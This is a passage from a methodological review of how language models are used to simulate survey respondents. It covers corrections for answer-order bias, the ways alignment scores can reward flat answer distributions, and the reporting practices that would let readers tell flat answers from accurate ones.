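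RBCorr can't be used on opinion questions without changes, because it balances right answers and opinion questions have none. It could instead place each option under each letter equally often, but PriDe essentially does this already. Of the three methods, only PriDe can separate a preference for a letter from a preference for the option under it without knowing the right answer.

### What counts as success without a right answer?

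The evidence for these corrections comes mostly from tests of accuracy, which can't be measured on opinion questions because they have no correct answers. Accuracy scores can also hide the bias. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tamba that tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were nearly always right whatever the order. Questions that a model nearly always gets right therefore can't show whether a correction would work on questions where it has no clear answer.

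One alternative is to check whether a model chooses every position equally often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which presents models with decisions about escalation and arms control, randomises the order of the answers in each run and runs a chi-square test on the positions chosen. It adjusts the results to account for running 32 such tests.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) uses a similar check on 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten options that represent the values of different cultural regions. A Latin square set the order of the options, so that each appeared in each position equally often. Across 17 models, the first position received more than its share of choices for nine of the ten regions. It accounted for 15.6% of the choices of the Confucian Asian option, for instance, where an even share would be 10%. The study rates the overall bias as low and credits the Latin square. But a Latin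 square only spreads a model's bias evenly over the options, so that no region gains from it overall, and the model itself stays just as biased. The low figure may instead mean that the models had little bias, or that the biases of different models cancelled out.

Choosing each position equally often is also too weak a test, because random answers pass it. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) removed the labels from MMLU questions and shuffled the options. Claude 3 Haiku's choices became more even than with either change alone, but its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, slightly below chance. Either change alone had lowered accuracy by at most three points. The larger drop looks more like a failure to match answers to options, although Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its shortcuts. Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so nobody would have noticed this failure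 on one, and the correction would have seemed successful.

Closeness to human answers is no better a test, because flattening a model's answers can raise its alignment score without adding any information. A more convincing test is to estimate the correction from some answer orders and apply it to others. The corrected answers to a question should agree across orders, while answers to different questions should still differ. Researchers could also include a few questions whose answers are clear from the prompt, such as the party preference of a persona who has just described voting for that party. A good correction should leave those answers intact.

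### Separate parameters for sharpness and position

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, estimate position preferences without reordering anything. They fitted one statistical model to the first-token probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Its main part gives each option a score,

score = s × (a × t + c + d),

and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Here t is the language model's ability, and a and c describe the option: c is its general appeal, and a is how that appeal changes with ability. The other two parameters belong to the language model. Its sharpness, s, makes all its answers more or less concentrated without changing their ranking, and d is its preference for the position in which the option appears. A further part lets a language model fall back on a fixed pattern of guesses when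 a question is too hard for it.

The full model predicted the language models' top choices on held-out data 70.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a standard version without the three additions. Removing only the position preferences lowered the figure to 70.6%, and removing only sharpness lowered it to 70.4%. The additions overlap a lot, so these results are weak evidence that d measures position bias accurately.

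Separating sharpness from position would be useful for surveys, where a tuned model's overconfidence and its preference for a particular answer letter both distort the answer. But researchers would have to remove the guessing part of the method, because it uses each question's right answer. They would also have to replace the single ability scale with several dimensions of opinion, since views on religion and on taxes aren't perfectly correlated.

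More seriously, every language model saw the options in the same order. If all of them favour A by the same amount, the fit can't separate this preference from the general appeal of the option that happens to be listed first, and c can absorb the whole effect. The method therefore mainly detects how a language model's position preference differs from that of the others. Giving different models different orders would solve this without requiring more prompts. Until someone tries it on opinion questions, the method is promising but not ready to use as a correction.

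### Answers without option letters

A seemingly simpler approach is to remove the option letters instead of correcting for them. Zheng and colleagues did this for open models by comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the standard deviation across positions to 7.0 points, about as much as PriDe did, but accuracy fell from 57.1% to 50.1%. The probability of a text also depends on how common its wording is, and position bias can remain because the options are still in a list.

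In the emulation test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the models replied freely without seeing a list of options, and another language model, the judge, sorted the replies into the survey's options. This takes a lot of computation, with 100 replies and 100 calls to the judge per question.

The judge's mistakes then become part of the model's score. On 200 replies, its agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.72 on the replies to which both assigned an option. The expert was a single member of the research team, so the check doesn't show how much two people would have disagreed. The judge could assign an option to only 79% to 87% of the base models' replies, depending on the model. Dropping the rest leaves the results unbiased only if the unclear replies would have been spread across the options in the same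 way as the clear ones.

Judges may also err in one direction. In *Stance Drift*, nine people and GPT-5.4 each sorted 100 arguments about abandoning AI into five levels of agreement. Individual people matched the majority of the nine 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 consistently classified arguments written to express "Disagree" as "Disagree strongly", which the human majority did not. The study covered only one topic, but this kind of error could badly distort a survey score. Suppose a model's replies match the people in the military example perfectly, but a judge moves half of the moderate answers to the nearer end of the scale. The judged distribution is then (0.55, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20). Its total variation distance from the human answers is 0.25, worse than the uniform answer's 0.20.

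A judge chooses from a list of lettered options, so it could have an order bias too. This risk seems smaller, because a clear reply has a correct category. In *Stance Drift*, averaging GPT-4o-mini's sorting over five shuffled orders barely changed the share of stances that survived being written and read back, from 0.570 to 0.569.

Verbalised distributions avoid the choice of a single letter, and they predict populations well. But the prompt usually still lists the options in order, as it did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' estimation task, and nobody appears to have tested whether reversing the list changes the percentages. It could, because the model writes the percentage for A first and the later numbers have to add up to what is left of 100, so an error in the first number affects all the others. Testing this would take only one more prompt per question.

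### Choosing a correction

For questions whose answers have no natural order, rotating the answers is the best choice when a researcher can read the model's probabilities, preferably by averaging the log-probabilities across rotations. PriDe is a reasonable substitute when there are too many questions to rotate the answers for every one. If the model returns only text, using a new random answer order for each sample has the same effect.

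For ordered scales, reversing the answer order in half the prompts is the best available option. Researchers should publish the results for both directions as well as the average, because a large gap between the two directions means the average may reflect a preference for the ends or the middle of the list. Batch calibration and RBCorr are better suited to tasks with right answers.

Free-text replies suit studies that need simulated people to talk, as long as several human readers check the judge on the same survey. For predicting a population's percentages, asking the model to state the distribution, with the answer options listed in both directions, takes less work and is probably more accurate. Studies of what the model itself would choose still need the other methods.

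## Which scores can tell a flat answer from an accurate one?

A useful score should rank an answer that contains information about people above one that contains none. Most distances fail this test on the military question, where people split (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). The uniform answer and the flat reversed answer (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30) both score better than the sharp answer (0.80, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01), even though the sharp answer ranks the options correctly. The table gives five other scores for the same three answers. Higher is better in every row.

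| Score | Uniform | Sharp, right ranking | Flat, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBench score | 0 | −100 | −25 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1/(1 + chi-square) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Finds the most common answer | tie | yes | no |
| Rank correlation of the options | undefined | 1.00 | −0.95 |

Only the last two rows put the sharp answer first, and both ignore how far off its percentages are.

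### Rescaling by the uniform answer's error

For SimBench, Hu and colleagues start from the score

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)),

where P is the people's answer distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform answer. On the military question the uniform answer's distance is 0.20, the sharp answer's 0.40 and the reversed answer's 0.25, which gives the scores in the table. All answers to one question share the same denominator, so rescaling can't change their order. It does make failure visible. The sharp answer's alignment score of 0.753 sounds respectable, while −100 plainly means that it did worse than no information.

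Rescaling is more useful for comparing groups, as it was with Mongolia and Myanmar, because a uniform answer scores 0 with every group that has its own denominator. But the same improvement over the uniform answer still produces different scores for different groups. A model whose distance is 0.04 lower than the uniform answer's scores 20 with a group whose distance from uniform is 0.20, and 9 with a group whose distance from uniform is 0.45. The score is therefore best read alongside the raw distance.

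If each question has its own denominator, the score becomes unstable when people are almost evenly split. If they answer (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), the uniform answer's distance is 0.01, and a model with a small error of 0.05 scores −400. One such question cancels out four perfect answers. If people split exactly evenly, the score is undefined.

Łajewska and colleagues applied the SimBench score to the General Social Survey. Their persona simulation had an average total variation distance of 0.31 and scored −64.7. A baseline shaped like a normal curve, which uses no information about the questions, had a distance of 0.25 and scored −0.1. With one denominator for the whole survey, a distance of 0.31 would have scored about −24, so a few questions with nearly even answers may account for much of the difference.

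Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing every question's distance by the uniform answer's average distance over the whole dataset. This makes the average score stable, and a uniform answer still averages 0. But a uniform answer no longer scores 0 on each question or with each group, and it again scores higher with divided groups. For example, if the dataset's average is 0.35, a uniform answer scores 43 on the military question and −29 with the more united group from the earlier comparison, which split (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03).

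SimBench found that models scored lower on specific groups than on the whole population, with the largest drop, 9.91 points, for groups defined by religious practice. If both scores used the same denominator and religious groups agree more among themselves than the population does, a uniform answer would also score lower on those groups. The models' drop is therefore weak evidence about what they know of religious people until it is compared with the drop for a uniform answer.

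A better denominator for comparing groups is the uniform answer's total distance over all the questions a group answered. The uniform answer then scores 0 for every group, and the score becomes unstable only if a group is split almost evenly on nearly every question.

### Finding the most common answer

Checking whether a model's top option matches people's top option distinguishes the sharp answer from the reversed one. Łajewska and colleagues refine this check for cases where people's first and second choices are too close to separate reliably. They resample the human answers 1,000 times, group the top option with any others whose confidence intervals overlap its own, and accept any option in that group as a match.

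On the General Social Survey, this reversed the ranking based on distances. The persona simulation found a top option on 70% of questions, and the normal-curve baseline did so on 45%. The simulation therefore did contain information that its overconfidence had hidden. The baseline's 45% also shows that a match rate needs to be compared with a baseline. On a set of Pew questions about family and relationships, the baseline's match rate of 39% was higher than that of two of the three persona simulations. It also had the best rank correlation of all, perhaps because people often prefer options near the middle of a scale.

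The check can pass a poor match and fail a close one. On a question about social life, about 47% of people and 92% of the simulated people chose the most popular option, which counts as a full success. On another question, people split 53% to 46% between two views and the simulated people split 45% to 54%. That counts as a complete failure, although the total variation distance was only 0.08. The tie rule doesn't apply because, with nearly 5,000 respondents, even a seven-point lead is too large to count as a tie.

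An exactly uniform answer has no top option, and many programs then pick the first one listed. If the first option is often the most popular in the survey, a model with no information gets credit for matching it. Researchers should count a tie among K options as 1/K of a match. They should also report a distance alongside the match rate, because a nearly flat answer of (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) matches the top option on the military question just as the true distribution does. Liu and colleagues' mixture of first-token and verbalised answers is based on the same idea of judging the top option and the spread separately.

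### Patterns across questions and groups

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers vary in the same way as people's. For example, one can correlate the model's average answer to each question with the human average. A uniform answer averages to the midpoint of every scale, so it doesn't correlate with the human averages.

Flattening a model's answers can't improve the correlation between its average answers and people's. If a researcher replaces 90% of the model's answers with uniform ones, then on questions with the same scale, every average moves nine-tenths of the way to the midpoint, but their order and the correlation stay the same. The correlation therefore can't show that answers are much too flat, so researchers need to report it with a measure of how much the answers vary, such as the ratio of the model's variation to people's.

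The same reasoning applies to differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each of the 15 pairs of their six groups, in both the model's answers and people's, and correlated the two sets of distances. Mixing in uniform answers shrinks all the model's distances by the same factor, so the rank correlation does not change. The table shows the correlation and the average ratio of the model's distances to the human ones when the models answered as individual people.

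| Model | Training | Rank correlation | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | base | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B | tuned | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | base | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B | tuned | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | base | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | tuned | 0.59 | 2.06 |

The base models make groups too similar, while the tuned models exaggerate the differences between them. A uniform answer would have a ratio of 0. The base models' true ratios may be lower than the table suggests, because random variation also makes groups differ. With 100 replies each, two identical groups would differ by about 0.1 by chance on a four-option question with evenly spread answers.

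The fifteen pairs are also not independent observations, because they come from only six groups. Four of those groups are political, so a model that distinguishes left from right will do well. It would do almost as well if it swapped the two sides, because exchanging Democrats' answers with Republicans' and very liberal people's with very conservative people's would leave most of the distances about the same. Matching distances therefore show that a model gives different answers for groups that differ, but one still has to check that its answers for each group are closest to that group's own.

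*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests whether models reproduce the relations between survey questions. In the World Values Survey, groups that score high on one question tend to score high or low on certain others. The study calculates these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, does the same for a model's versions of the groups, and compares the two sets. OpinionGPT, the fine-tuned model, came closer than persona prompting to people's answers on single questions, but it matched the correlations less well, scoring 0.090 against 0.158 for persona prompting. Two random halves of the human respondents matched at 0.999. Shuffling the groups separately for each question, which destroys the relations and keeps everything else, gave −0.004.

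So both methods recovered very little of the structure. The model, Phi-3-mini, was small, and larger models might do better. But the result shows that improving the usual scores can leave the relations between opinions as wrong as before, or make them worse.

Even structural scores can favour flat answers if they measure distance. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* also reports the typical error in the correlations, which was 0.638 for OpinionGPT, 0.679 for persona prompting and 0.849 for the shuffled groups. Correlations across ten shuffled groups still differ from 0 by chance, typically by about 1/3. A model that set every correlation to 0 would avoid that variation and have an error of about √(0.849² − 1/9), or 0.78, so it would beat the shuffled data without capturing any relationship between opinions.

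### Movement from the unprompted answer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measure whether naming a country moves a model towards that country's answers. Their score, directional alignment, is

d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where B is the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer after the prompt names a country, H the human distribution and d a distance from 0 to 1. They tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. Asking how someone from the country would answer gave gains of 0.075 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.073 for GPT-5.4, 0.034 for Qwen3-235B and 0.019 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For all but Claude, asking the model to answer as if it came from the country helped less.

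Flattening alone can produce gains of this size. On the military question, replacing the sharp answer with a uniform one reduces the normalised Wasserstein distance by 0.08, even though the uniform answer contains no information about any country. The models in this study each gave a single option per question, so the equivalent for them is a move from the end of a scale towards its middle. A model that picks "A great deal of confidence" has a distance of 0.333 from the people in the example. If it switches to "A fair amount", the distance falls by 0.067 to 0.267, even though "A great deal of confidence" was the most common answer.

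On religious questions, GPT-5.4 placed Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it, as in the survey. A general shift towards the middle can't separate countries in this way, so some of the measured movement was clearly more than that. The results for trust in institutions look more like such a shift, since GPT-5.4 moved several low-trust countries towards the middle and missed China's unusually high trust.

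A control would show how much of a gain is specific to one country. The researcher compares how far the prompt about Jordan moves the answers towards Jordan with how far it moves them towards the other twelve countries. If the movement is about the same, the prompt has only made the answers a safer guess for any country. Refusals also need checking, because Gemini's best result covers only 79% of the questions.

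### A harsher distance

The models in the security survey from *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* looked close to human experts by Jensen-Shannon divergence but mostly far from them by chi-square. Six models had each simulated a published survey of 20 practitioners, ten times over. The chi-square score was 1/(1 + χ²), with

χ² = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ,

where p is the model's answer and q the human one. Dividing by the human share makes errors on rare options expensive. If a model is 10 points too high on an option that half of people chose, the error adds 0.02. On an option that 5% chose, the same error adds 0.20. The study concludes that the models had the general shape right and put too much probability on rare options.

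Chi-square can therefore expose a flat answer when people largely agree. If their answers split (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01), a uniform answer scores 0.69 on the Jensen-Shannon scale but only 0.12 on the chi-square scale, where the sharp answer scores 0.97. Chi-square doesn't help when people are divided, as on the military question. The two scales also differ for reasons unrelated to the models, so a lower score on chi-square than on Jensen-Shannon doesn't by itself mean a worse match.

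Chi-square is also unreliable with only 20 respondents. If 5% of practitioners would choose an option, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 respondents choose it, and χ² is then infinite for any model that gives the option a nonzero probability. Some of the mismatch in the security survey could come from the small human sample.

### How high can a score go?

A perfect model wouldn't get a perfect score, because surveys reach only a sample of the population. Suppose a model's answer to the military question is exactly right for the whole population, and 100 people took the survey. The model's distance from their answers would average 0.066, which gives a SimBench score of just under 70. Groups with fewer respondents therefore look harder to predict, even when a model is equally accurate about them.

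Researchers usually estimate this limit by splitting the respondents into random halves and scoring one half against the other. Ahnert and colleagues instead repeatedly draw a third of the respondents. Comparing halves gives too pessimistic a limit for a model that predicts percentages directly. Each half has only half the respondents, and both contribute error, so the distance between them is on average about twice the distance between the full sample and the true population.

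*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how widely the limit can vary within one survey. Across questions, the average answers in two halves of the sample correlated at 0.98, and a model's predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71, which left plenty of room for improvement. Differences between ideological groups correlated at only 0.35 between the halves. One fine-tuned model reached 0.47 with a half-sample, which is above 0.35 but below the limit of √0.35, or 0.59. The limit is higher than the correlation between halves because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. For the full sample, the study estimates the reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves, and takes the square root, which gives a limit of about 0.72 for the ideological differences.

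Sampling noise also makes differences between human groups look larger than they are. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), it made up about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers. A model whose differences were exactly the right size would therefore seem to show differences only 90% as large as the human ones. The study corrects for this by using the covariance between two halves of the respondents, which keeps only the variation that both halves share.

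Estimating a model's answer distribution from repeated samples adds noise to its score. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random numbers, corrects for this. It pools the model's sample with the reference sample, randomly splits the pool 999 times, and subtracts the average distance between the parts from the measured distance between the original samples. Applied to surveys, this correction would keep a perfect model from scoring no better than a uniform answer just because it was sampled few times.

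When a model predicts individuals' answers, differences between similar people limit its accuracy much more than sampling error does. Two respondents of the same age, education and party often disagree, and no model that sees only those traits can get both right. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, researchers train a statistical model on real answers and test it on people it hasn't seen. Ahnert and colleagues use random forests, which average many decision trees, and treat the forests' accuracy as the maximum, although a better predictor might exist.

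Language models often do worse than much simpler predictors. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* compared three language models with a standard regression on six personal traits. The models' agreement with the real answers was lower than the regression's in four of six comparisons. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models predicted distributions close to the real totals, but their log loss and Brier scores for individual answers were no better than those of simple baselines. *Beyond Averages* found that no model predicted the distribution of purchase quantities better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions, although the models' average quantities looked good.

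Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, put all these comparisons on one scale. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to complete a 68-item questionnaire about work. A combined score covered the answer distributions, the relations between items, differences between groups and three other properties. The best model scored 0.81, fairly close to the limit of 0.89 set by the real answers of the same 100 people. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces each item's distribution and the correlations between items, came just as close without a language model, scoring 0.82 after training on other employees.

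One structural score compares how strongly each item reflects an underlying trait, such as engagement at work, in the model's answers and in people's. For 10 of the 37 models tested, the score was no better than when the items were shuffled at random. When all items reflect the trait in the same direction, the score is high almost regardless of how strongly each item reflects it, much as an alignment score is high for a uniform answer.

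### What a study should report

A reader could tell a flat answer from an accurate one if studies reported the following:

- **The uniform answer's score** on the same questions, with the same distance and for each group. This catches models that score well only because their answers are flat, and rankings of groups that reflect only how divided the groups are.
- **The spread of answers** for the model and for people, in each option order as well as on average. This catches overconfidence, and also models that follow the letters and look undecided once the orders are averaged.
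- **The match rate for the most common answer**, next to a simple baseline's. This catches a small distance that hides the wrong majority.
- **The correlation and relative size of group differences.** The correlation catches a model that gives everyone much the same answer, and the size catches caricatures.
- **The score against the wrong groups.** This catches gains that come from safer answers instead of knowledge of the group in the prompt.
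- **Every temperature, exclusion and correction**, chosen on questions outside the test. This catches scores that rose because researchers adjusted the settings to the human answers.
- **The limit from sampling error and the score of a simple predictor trained on human data.** The limit catches models that look poor only because the survey was small, and the predictor catches models that add nothing to ordinary statistics.
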